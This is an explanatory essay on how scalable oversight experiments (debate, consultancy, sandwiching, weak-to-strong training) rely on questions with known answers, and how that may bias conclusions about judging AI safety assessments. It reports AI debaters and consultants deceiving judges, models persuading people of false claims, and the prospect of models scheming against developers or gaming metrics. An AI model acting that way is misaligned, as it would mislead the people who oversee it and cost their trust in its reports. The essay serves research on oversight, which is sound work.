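# Selection bias from choosing oversight tasks because their answers can be checked

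## Why do oversight experiments use questions whose answers are already known?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with how a person or a weaker AI system can supervise an AI system on tasks where the supervisor alone cannot reliably judge the output. Researchers run experiments to test ways of helping the supervisor, and they generally use questions whose correct answers somebody already knows, although they intend the methods for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. This choice of questions is a plausible source of selection bias, because the questions studied may differ systematically from the questions the conclusions are about.

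Developers need oversight methods because of how they train chatbots. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while working at the AI company OpenAI, Leike (2023) argued that AI systems keep taking on harder tasks while the range of tasks people can evaluate does not grow to match, so RLHF should start to fail at some point. His example was a model that writes an entire code base. No human reader will catch every subtle bug in it, but if a second model identifies a line and an input on which that line misbehaves, the reader can check that one claim fairly easily. Much of the field relies on the hope that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and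 that help makes evaluation easier still.

Judging whether a body of research shows that a new AI model is safe is harder than checking a code base, which can at least be run. Suppose that a developer's AI agents have produced two hundred studies of the next model. Some tested its behaviour, some examined its internal workings, and some measured how often the tests themselves miss deception. Somebody now has to combine them into what the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its developers. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 95 in 100 of the models rated 95 per cent safe really are safe. Even if every study were sound, the estimate could still be wrong, because, according to the paper *Automated Alignment is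 Harder Than You Think* (2026), people can combine correct research into an overconfident assessment. Nobody can look up the correct probability afterwards. The case is realistic. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, described his work at the AI company Anthropic, where by then the company's model, Claude, wrote almost all of the research code and did most of the reading of transcripts.

### Overseers, protocols and scores

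The overseer, or judge, is the person or weaker model whose judgment a method tries to improve. A protocol is a fixed procedure for helping the overseer. One of the simplest is giving the overseer a list of AI-written criticisms. In debate, a more elaborate protocol, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a side. An audience member at Leike's talk described doing something similar with people. Physicists tell him things about quantum gravity that he does not really understand, so he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other.

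Measuring whether an oversight protocol such as debate helps requires an answer key, meaning the labels that the experiment treats as correct when it scores the overseer. The protocol's benefit is the overseer's accuracy with it minus the overseer's accuracy in a stated comparison condition, and both are scored against the key. One comparison condition is consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI system argue for one answer, right or wrong. Suppose judges reach 76 per cent accuracy after a debate, 60 per cent after a consultancy and 70 per cent with no help. Debate then has a benefit of 16 points over consultancy but only 6 over no help, so a claim that debate "works" is incomplete unless it names the comparison.

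Weak-to-strong training is another approach to the same problem. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a set-up from Leike's time at OpenAI in which researchers first train a small model on the correct labels for half of the training data. The small model then labels the other half, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those flawed labels. The large model may copy its teacher's mistakes, or it may do better than its teacher because it already understands the task and the labels only need to elicit that understanding. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for a future AI that knows more than its supervisors. Leike called this reasoning by analogy, not a proof, because humans differ from small models.

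The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{teacher}}$ is the accuracy of the weak teacher, $A_{\text{student}}$ is the accuracy of the strong model after training on the teacher's labels, and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has closed 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores less than 0.

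All three accuracies in PGR require an answer key, and two of the three models also train on one. In a 2026 post, Leike names PGR as the way to measure progress in scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation. Unsupervised elicitation means drawing correct answers out of a model without any trusted labels, but measuring its progress with PGR still requires them.

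### Sandwiching

If a task is hard for the people who supervise it, the answer key has to come from somewhere else, and people who know more are an obvious source. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a research programme on this idea. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, and then to help the first group reproduce the judgments of the second.

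In her translation example, people fluent in both English and French supply demonstrations and feedback, which researchers use to fine-tune an existing translation model. The quality of that model's translations is the benchmark. People who know one language and barely know the other, perhaps with only a dictionary, then supervise training without the fluent people's help. They use whatever protocol the researchers want to test, such as a model that explains technical terms or a scheme that splits the problem into pieces for many workers. If the model they supervised translates as well as the benchmark model, the protocol has made up for what its overseers did not know.

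The non-experts supervise the model, the experts supply the answer key, and the score is how closely the non-experts match the experts. An experiment can also skip the second round of training: the non-experts answer questions with a model's help, and the researchers mark their answers against the experts' key. Either way, the experts' knowledge must not leak into the tools that the non-experts use, or the test compares the experts' knowledge with itself. Cotra's other examples put people who cannot program in charge of a coding model, and people who know very little economics or physics in charge of a model that writes long answers in those subjects. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned the idea into an experimental design, using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided people and the general AI systems of the time fail, and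 added a proof-of-concept experiment.

Cotra wanted tasks she called "fuzzy", such as giving health advice, summarising and writing stories, for which no simple signal that a computer can generate is good enough to train on. Go does not qualify, even though AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top players could not recognise as good. A computer can tell exactly who won a game, and with enough training that signal brings out the program's full ability without a person judging any moves. As a rule of thumb, Cotra suggested that a task is probably not fuzzy enough if researchers can reach superhuman performance on it without collecting any human feedback or demonstrations. Her second rule was that there should not already be a dataset that simply demonstrates what people want. This rule is hard to reconcile with experimental practice, because an existing dataset is by far the cheapest source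 of known answers.

"Crisp" and "fuzzy" have since acquired slightly different senses. In the 2024 talk, Leike spoke of ambiguous, fuzzy tasks that might not have "one crisp, correct answer". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook that fuzzy tasks lack clear and objective criteria for success. In this later sense, a crisp task has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, and a fuzzy task does not. Translation is fuzzy in Cotra's sense, since no program can grade it properly, but closer to crisp in the later sense, since bilingual readers will mostly agree that a bad translation is bad.

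A task is checkable if researchers can get an accepted answer key at the time of the experiment, whether the question is crisp or fuzzy. Whether a large program contains a security hole is a crisp question, but if nobody has found the hole, no key exists yet. A fuzzy question can be checkable if an experimenter treats the majority vote of an expert panel as the key, though that key is only as reliable as the vote.

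### Real, hard and with a known answer

Leike told an audience in 2023 that he wanted three things from a test task. It should come from the real world, so that the experiment measures something that matters outside it. It should be too hard for people to evaluate directly, so that assistance can help. And it should have ground truth, or at least some way to tell whether the assistance helped. He then pointed out that these requirements conflict, because a real task that people cannot evaluate does not come with ground truth.

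It is easy enough to find questions with any two of the three properties of being real, being hard enough that people need help, and having answers that can be checked. Everyday questions to a chatbot are real and people can mark the answers, but those people did not need help. Questions about good economic policy are real and hard, but Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for answering them. A puzzle with a hidden solution can be as hard as its maker likes, and the maker knows the answer, but the puzzle is made up. A shortage of good datasets is only part of the problem, because in many fields the answer key is itself a product of human judgment. The stronger the case that people cannot judge a task, the less reason there is to trust an answer key that people wrote.

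Two kinds of answer key partly avoid this problem. The first is the outcome, which can be observed by running the code or performing the experiment. When the 2023 discussion turned to chess, Leike called it really easy to evaluate, because one only has to look at who won. Chess has a perfect key, but it fails his second requirement, since nobody needs help, or even an understanding of the strategy, to see who won. Where outcomes are quick and easy to observe, a developer can train on them directly, and the overseer has nothing to do. In other cases, the outcome may take a long time to appear, or nobody may want it to happen. A year later, Leike gave the example of judging whether an AI agent harmed somebody over a long series of actions, which he did not want to find out by letting the agent proceed.

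Sandwiching is the other way around the problem, but it works only where there are experts one can trust. Leike objects that neither approach scales, because at some point there will be nobody left to hire who gives better labels. He preferred to plant a known flaw in a real answer and test whether the overseer finds it, which provides a partial answer key but makes the test somewhat artificial.

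Scoring an overseer means comparing its verdicts with correct ones. Nobody has correct verdicts for the target tasks, the ones on which people mean to use a protocol, and if some source reliably supplied them, developers would use that source instead of the protocol. Studying the target tasks can therefore look impossible by definition. Leike granted in 2024 that supervising a yes-or-no judgment without labels "seems, a priori, impossible", but he argued that this bare statement of the problem leaves out the other tasks people can supervise and the AI systems that can help them.

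The reply is fair, but it means the evidence is indirect. An experiment on other tasks measures how well a protocol works on those tasks, so applying the result to the safety assessment requires an inference. That inference is only as good as the resemblance between the tasks tested and the tasks the assessment covers.

### The streetlight effect

An old joke illustrates this habit of searching where searching is easiest, now known as the streetlight effect. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gave the earliest printing he knew of, from the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square. The man says he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching in the square because "the light's better up here". Evan Esar printed a version with a drunk and a lamppost in his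 joke dictionary in 1945, according to another message headed *Joke*. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to scientific method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search". The science writer David Freedman titled a 2010 article in the magazine *Discover* "The Streetlight Effect".

An oversight protocol may do well in experiments because of the features that made its test questions checkable, and do worse on the judgments people need it for, which lack those features. People who measure AI capabilities have a related problem. Even the plan in *Benchmarking real work* to test AI systems on actual jobs would probably miss the fuzziest tasks.

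The joke is a little unfair to the researchers. The man cannot find his money in Copley Square however long he looks, but a protocol's failure on easy, checkable questions gives some reason to doubt it on harder ones. Noam Chomsky has compared science in general to the man under the lamp, saying it has no other choice. How much the use of checkable questions distorts the findings has to be worked out case by case.

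Leike's 2026 post describes an attempt to move away from easily checked tasks. He wrote that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks and had not made much progress. The team did not really know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. This is a guess about one company's unpublished work, and it concerns a disappointing result, whereas the worry about choosing checkable tasks is mostly that they make oversight methods look better than they are. If the guess is right, though, the labelled fuzzy tasks were an unrepresentative selection of fuzzy tasks, and they would not resemble the safety assessment, which takes a great deal of reasoning.

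## Which tasks did the main experiments use, and did the results vary with the task?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested debate and AI assistance mostly on multiple-choice questions, and they repeatedly used a reading test called QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"). Its questions have four possible answers each and are about texts of roughly 5,000 words. People can usually answer if they have read the text but can only guess if they haven't. Experimenters can therefore easily make a competent reader an expert by providing the text, or a non-expert by withholding it or limiting the reading time.

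Protocols helped most where the overseer lacked a text that the AI could read and quote. Where both had the same information, the benefit was small, absent or negative. So the results varied with the task, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether they vary with crispness, because almost every question was crisp.

### Exam questions and stories against the clock

Anthropic's 2022 proof-of-concept experiment used QuALITY and MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The team expected its model to know specialist facts that participants did not, but to be bad at combining them, which would leave participants something to contribute. On QuALITY, participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages. They could question the model, a chat assistant, in any way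 they liked.

Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. On MMLU, their average accuracy was 57 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the model, a gain of 18 points. On QuALITY it was 49 per cent alone and 77 per cent with the model, a gain of 28 points. The model by itself reached at best 66 per cent on MMLU and 67 per cent on QuALITY, about 10 points below the assisted participants on each task. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90 per cent or more on both.

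These averages leave out two of the ten participants. In each group of five, one person did far better unaided than the other four (84 per cent against 57 on MMLU, 89 against 49 on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The team removed both because sandwiching requires overseers who know less than the model, and it acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases in which assistance fails. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63 and 57 per cent, and the measured benefit would have been smaller unless the model had helped these two as much as it helped everyone else.

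Unlike overseers of a real safety assessment, participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The team was more concerned that the questions were unambiguous, multiple-choice and of a type common on the web, so the model had probably had some training on them.

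In this experiment, participants working on QuALITY reported that the model was more useful for factual questions than for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was. The more open the question, the more the model seemed to invent details or rely on weak hints. This bears on crispness, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from participants' notes and the team did not score the two types of question separately.

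### Debates about short stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the first debate experiments on QuALITY, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They paid people who knew a story to write one argument for the correct answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who read both arguments and could briefly scan the story did no better than judges who saw no arguments.

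The same researchers added replies, since a real debate has them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers wrote counter-arguments and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment. The comparison group had the same time, story and quoted excerpts, but no arguments.

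The judges without arguments were right 74.8 per cent of the time. Those with arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time after the first round and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments, and the differences were not statistically significant. The team then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, but the arguments still made no reliable difference. Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average. The team did not rule out that debate might help on highly technical tasks.

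Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same dataset and got a positive result. Their judges saw only the excerpts of the story that debaters chose to quote, which an interface marked as genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of human debates and 74 per cent of human consultancies, a difference that is only just significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.04).

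So the same reading test gave a null result and a positive one, and much of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. In the Parrish experiments, judges could look things up, and the researchers compared judging with arguments to judging without them. In the Michael experiment, judges relied entirely on the debaters, and the researchers compared two advocates with one who might be lying. The Michael experiment had no condition without help, but judges in one would have been close to guessing at random, since in 91 per cent of debates they started out between 45 and 55 per cent confident in either answer.

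Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human debaters and consultants. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy vanished, with judges right in 78 per cent of AI debates and 80 per cent of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, repeated itself, and lied badly. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40 per cent of the time, while a dishonest GPT-4 did so 13 per cent of the time.

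A few months later, debate helped again when the debaters were stronger. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Language models judging in the same conditions scored 76, 54 and 48 per cent. The 60 per cent figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, while the debates and consultancies used 47, so the 28-point benefit over no help is a little less certain than the 10-point benefit over consultancy.

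Much of that benefit may come from the quotations. In an experiment with model judges, Khan and colleagues compared transcripts that contained only verified quotes, only arguments, or both. Quotes alone gave the highest accuracy and arguments alone the lowest. Adding arguments to the quotes mostly helped the debater on the wrong side. They pointed out that a debater without verified quotes could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. They expected useful versions of debate to need something similar to verified quotes, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

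### How a question reaches the final test

Khan and colleagues give the fullest account of how they chose their questions, and an example from Parrish and colleagues makes the procedure easier to follow. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship that carries off a group of people in a story. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. One writer defended the wrong answer by arguing that masters who want undamaged captives are probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

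For QuALITY, paid workers read the whole text and wrote questions with four possible answers, and they were encouraged to make the wrong ones attractive. This step already excludes questions whose answer nobody can state in a line and questions whose best answer no one has thought of yet.

Khan and colleagues also kept only science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, because judges were unlikely to know anything about them beforehand. This rule allows the question about the alien ship but excludes questions about articles in the magazine *Slate*, such as one asking why the author tells a story about his vehicle (the keyed answer is that he wants to make a point about the economy). It removes questions about the real world, which judges would already have knowledge and opinions about.

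The next filter removes questions on which informed people disagree. For QuALITY, other workers answered each question with as much time as they wanted. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if all of these workers chose the keyed answer and rated the question answerable and unambiguous. The writer's intended answer also had to match the one the workers voted for. The question about the alien ship would have been dropped if one worker had thought that the masters might well be bounty hunters.

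Another group of readers had only 45 seconds with the text, and a question was kept only if fewer than half of them answered it correctly. This removes questions that a reader can answer by skimming or by common sense. The careful readers also had to report that the question needed more than a minimal amount of context. Michael and colleagues applied a similar rule to avoid questions that a debater could settle with a single quote.

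Khan and colleagues then cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. They checked the remaining questions by hand and discarded those that no longer made sense, such as questions with "all of the above" among the answers. Because people remember stories, each story could appear only once, which removed some good questions. This left 200 questions for experiments with people, 47 of which formed the final test.

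A question that passes this selection is nearly impossible to answer for someone who has not read the story, but people who have read it agree on the answer. Sandwiching experiments need such questions. The selection also removes fuzzy questions, because a crisp question is roughly one that informed readers all answer the same way.

The unanimity rule could still let some disputed questions through, however, because the panels were small. Michael and colleagues note that each question had three careful readers in QuALITY's training set and five in its development set. Suppose that 80 per cent of all careful readers would choose the keyed answer. If readers judge independently, a panel of three is unanimous with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ and a panel of five with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Some disputed questions did get through. After their debates, the human debaters rated the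 keyed answer as completely arguable in 10 per cent of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3 per cent. The researchers blamed a bad question, at least partly, for 13 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong.

Judges in that experiment scored better by picking the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. When a question was ambiguous, the judge therefore had to work out what the writer had meant. Michael and colleagues say that an AI system answering real users would instead have to resolve ambiguity from the user's situation and reasons for asking.

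### Debate on nine tasks

Khan and colleagues tried other tasks before settling on QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did better than GPT-4 answering alone on only one of ten standard benchmarks, TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. Using a weaker judge did not help either. Anthropic's Claude 2 did no better on MMLU after reading a debate between two copies of GPT-4 than it did unaided. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they had the impression that the debaters did not know enough to build a convincing case.

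They recommended QuALITY to other researchers partly because a judge who has not seen the story cannot ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, as a judge with the same information as the debaters can. The other reason was that models assigned a wrong answer to a mathematics or exam question often conceded, since their training had encouraged honesty. Concessions make a protocol look better than it is, because the judge picks the side that has not conceded. Leaving out those benchmarks was therefore sensible, but it meant that the best-known positive result for debate came from the one setting where they had already found that debate worked.

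Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind then ran a broader comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and consultants. The judges were all language models: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Three of the nine tasks were extractive, meaning that the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge could not see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks were closed, meaning that everyone saw only the question. These were MMLU, TruthfulQA, the ordinary version of GPQA, school mathematics problems answered in code, and artificial logic puzzles. The ninth, MMMU, had college-level questions with images, which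 the judge also saw.

On the extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. Gemma 7B did no better after a debate than without one. All four judges, including Gemma 7B, did best when they had the article itself.

Results on the closed tasks were much less favourable to debate. Debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat giving the judge no help depended on the judge model. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On that reading, debate had a small benefit or none, and the evidence for a benefit is weak because only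 one of the four judges improved significantly. On the image questions, debate and no help did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

The most consistent finding is that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but this is partly because of how the experiment defines consultancy. The researchers order the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues admit. When they looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would itself have given, judges were more accurate after consultancy than after debate on the extractive tasks. On the closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well either way and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. The consultant had picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time on extractive tasks, 84 per cent on closed tasks and 71 per cent on image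 questions, so judges were usually right to agree with it. Debate was better when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, which is when oversight matters most.

None of the nine tasks is fuzzy. Kenton and colleagues left out MMLU's business ethics section, as Khan and colleagues had done, because its questions lacked clearly correct answers. The closest thing to evidence about ambiguity is a set of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, 12 on TruthfulQA and 12 on the logic puzzles. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a mistake in reasoning, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opposing argument. On TruthfulQA, 6 of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by reading the question in a way that suited its side. Because the set includes only failures, it can't give a failure rate for either task. The debates do suggest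 that a judge can reason badly even when the question is clear, and that ambiguity gives a dishonest debater another way to win.

### Weak-to-strong training on language, chess and chat

Weak-to-strong training was tested on tasks that varied more in crispness. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the OpenAI experiment described earlier on three types of task. Standard language tasks ask a model to classify text, for instance by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Chess puzzles ask it to find the best move. Chat preferences record which of two chatbot replies people liked better, the kind of data used in RLHF.

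The strong models recovered the largest share of the gap between their weak teacher and the ceiling on the language tasks. Results on the chess puzzles were mixed, and worse when the teacher was much weaker than the student. On chat preferences, the strong models recovered little of the gap. Chat preferences are the least crisp of the three tasks, because readers can disagree about which reply is better, and the closest to what developers train on. These results fit the idea that weak-to-strong training works on crisp tasks and fails on fuzzy ones, but they don't establish it.

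The chess results are evidence against the conclusion that crispness determined the score. A chess puzzle has a best move that a computer can confirm, so it is at least as crisp as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, yet chess scored lower than the language tasks. A language model is trained on far more ordinary prose than chess, so it may have had more relevant ability on the language tasks for a weak teacher's labels to draw out.

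PGR can also exaggerate differences between tasks, because it divides by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling's. Suppose that a weak teacher gets 60 per cent on a language task and the ceiling is 90. Each extra point of student accuracy then adds about 0.03 to PGR. On a chat task, human raters might disagree so often about replies that even the ceiling model gets only 72 per cent, while the teacher gets 66. Each extra point would then add about 0.17, so small changes in accuracy would change PGR on the chat task a lot, and the score would partly reflect noise in the answer key.

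### The experiments side by side

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the protocol's score first. Where a study used several comparison conditions, it lists each of them.

| Experiment | Task | Comparison condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | QuALITY, brief access to story | No arguments | No benefit |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | QuALITY, brief access to story | Same excerpts, no arguments | 72 against 75 |
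| Anthropic | MMLU | No help | 75 against 57 |
| Anthropic | QuALITY, five minutes | No help | 77 against 49 |
| Michael and colleagues | QuALITY, story withheld | Consultancy | Human debaters 84 against 74; GPT-4 78 against 80 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | QuALITY, story withheld | Consultancy; no help | 88 against 78; 88 against 60 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Three extractive tasks | No help | Debate better for three of four judges |
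| Kenton and colleagues | Five closed tasks | No help | Better for one judge, worse for two, no clear difference for one |
| Burns and colleagues | Language, chess, chat preferences | Weak teacher and ceiling (PGR) | Highest on language, mixed on chess, low on chat |

The experiments differ in more than their tasks, so the task alone may not explain the differences in the results column. The overseers were sometimes people and sometimes models, most of which have long since been superseded. Khan and colleagues advised testing weaker judges with stronger debaters again once better models arrived. The room for improvement also differs. A judge who has to guess on a two-answer question can gain up to 50 percentage points, while one who already gets 85 per cent right can gain at most 15.

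The tasks also differ in how their wrong answers were chosen or made. On QuALITY, one debater defends the wrong answer that human readers found most tempting. For most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, Kenton and colleagues picked one of the wrong options at random. They made the wrong logic proofs by changing "is" to "is not" or the reverse, and took the wrong mathematics answers from faulty code that a model had written. A judge's accuracy depends partly on how convincing the wrong answer is, and these methods produce wrong answers that differ widely in this respect.

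The fairest way to isolate one property of a task is to keep the question and change only that property. Kenton and colleagues did this for information by including GPQA twice, once with the expert's explanation available to the debaters and once without it. They did not do the same for crispness, for example by including a question once in a clear wording and once in an ambiguous one. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, tasks that differed in crispness also differed in subject matter, the form of the answer and the source of the labels.

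### Judges who already have an opinion

From 2022 to 2024, the range of tasks grew from one or two datasets to nine. The additions brought new subjects and new kinds of gap between debater and judge, but every question still had an answer key. Michael and colleagues had named two omissions of a different sort. They had not tried political, ethical or otherwise ideologically charged questions, and their judges came to each story with no strong opinion, so they could not see how debate affects people who have already made up their minds.

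More recent work has examined the judge's existing beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's tendency to favour what they already think as a separate problem for scalable oversight. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model tried to persuade people of true and false claims. This setup is closer to consultancy than to debate, since nobody argued the other side.

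When people were unsure of the answer, the model persuaded them of false claims as easily as of true ones. True claims had an advantage only when the person was already confident of them. People gave only 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. In one experiment that also used human persuaders, truth gave the humans a larger advantage than it gave the models. The researchers suggest that truth's advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

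Khan and colleagues had seen the same with consultants, whose growing skill made judges less accurate, and the opposite with debaters. Nearly all the judges in the QuALITY experiments were unsure at the start, because the researchers had chosen stories that nobody would know. A lone advocate for a falsehood does best with unsure judges, which helps to explain why debate beat consultancy so easily. The people in the persuasion experiments had convictions of their own, but the researchers still scored them on claims whose truth was known in advance.

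## How do the judgments oversight is meant for differ from test questions?

Unlike the judges and participants in the debate and assistance experiments, the overseer of a safety assessment has no list of answers to choose from, and much of the work is deciding how much weight to give the evidence.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes the judgments people must make as AI agents carry out more and more alignment research. This research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. At first, the agents run experiments and watch other models for misbehaviour, while people set the targets and assemble the assessment. People have to judge whether a result would hold outside the experiment, whether a model has learned to game a metric,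 and whether all the evidence together is enough. Later, the agents propose research directions and write the assessments themselves, and people evaluate both much as a funding body evaluates the work it paid for.

Agents also make judgment calls in work that looks clear-cut. An agent that searches for situations where a model misbehaves must decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to construct and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. A judge in a QuALITY debate makes no comparable decisions, because the experimenters have already chosen the question and the two answers.

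### Why an answer key can be missing

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR gene editing, and writing a novel as tasks that are hard to verify. Each is hard to verify for a different reason, which matters when measuring an overseer's accuracy.

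A discovery is hard to verify in advance because nobody knows the answer yet. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a whole field being wrong: most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the luminiferous aether. Physicists gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An overseer who rejected the aether in 1880 would have been right, but a panel of leading physicists would probably have marked the answer wrong.

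A Mars plan would also either work or fail, but finding out would require flying the mission. Less extreme cases are common. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer cheaply, with healthcare and large-scale engineering, where evaluation is expensive. Experimenters can sometimes pay for a few expensive checks, so these tasks may have only a short answer key.

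There may be no determinate answer to how good a novel is. Readers can agree that a competent novel is better than an incoherent one, but two good novels may succeed in different ways, and nothing further would settle which is better. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) gives a similar account of open-ended requests to AI systems: several responses can be valid, and each may satisfy only some aspects of the request. An experimenter can still count how often an overseer agrees with a panel of readers, but that number measures agreement rather than accuracy, because there is no correct answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, but this does not remove the problem, because the answer key records whichever response somebody decided to count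 as better.

Amodei's list leaves out questions that would be dangerous to check, which are the ones safety assessments are about. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a new model would work against its developers if it got the chance, but giving it that chance would be dangerous, as in Leike's example of an agent that might harm somebody.

An overseer can be right or wrong about a question whose answer is unknown, or expensive or dangerous to check. Only indeterminate questions have no true answer. A safety assessment can involve both kinds. Whether the next model is scheming has a true answer. How strongly a given experiment bears on that question is less clearly determinate, because it depends partly on what a reviewer already believes, and two careful reviewers may differ without either being mistaken. The final probability is also hard to evaluate, because only a long series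 of estimates can show whether an assessor is calibrated, and a developer cannot release a hundred possibly dangerous models to find out.

### Questions on which people are reliably wrong

A fuzzy task may be easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

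A majority vote among reviewers can correct random errors but not systematic ones. If 101 reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If something misleading about the question lowers each reviewer's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers makes the result worse. A vote therefore cannot supply the answer key for tasks on which reviewers err systematically, so fuzzy datasets with trustworthy human labels come mostly from tasks that are easy to supervise.

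Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to contain many hard-to-supervise tasks because researchers cannot measure alignment directly. They measure proxies instead, such as a model's score on an honesty test, or the behaviour of a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to infer from the proxy how a more capable model will behave in the world.

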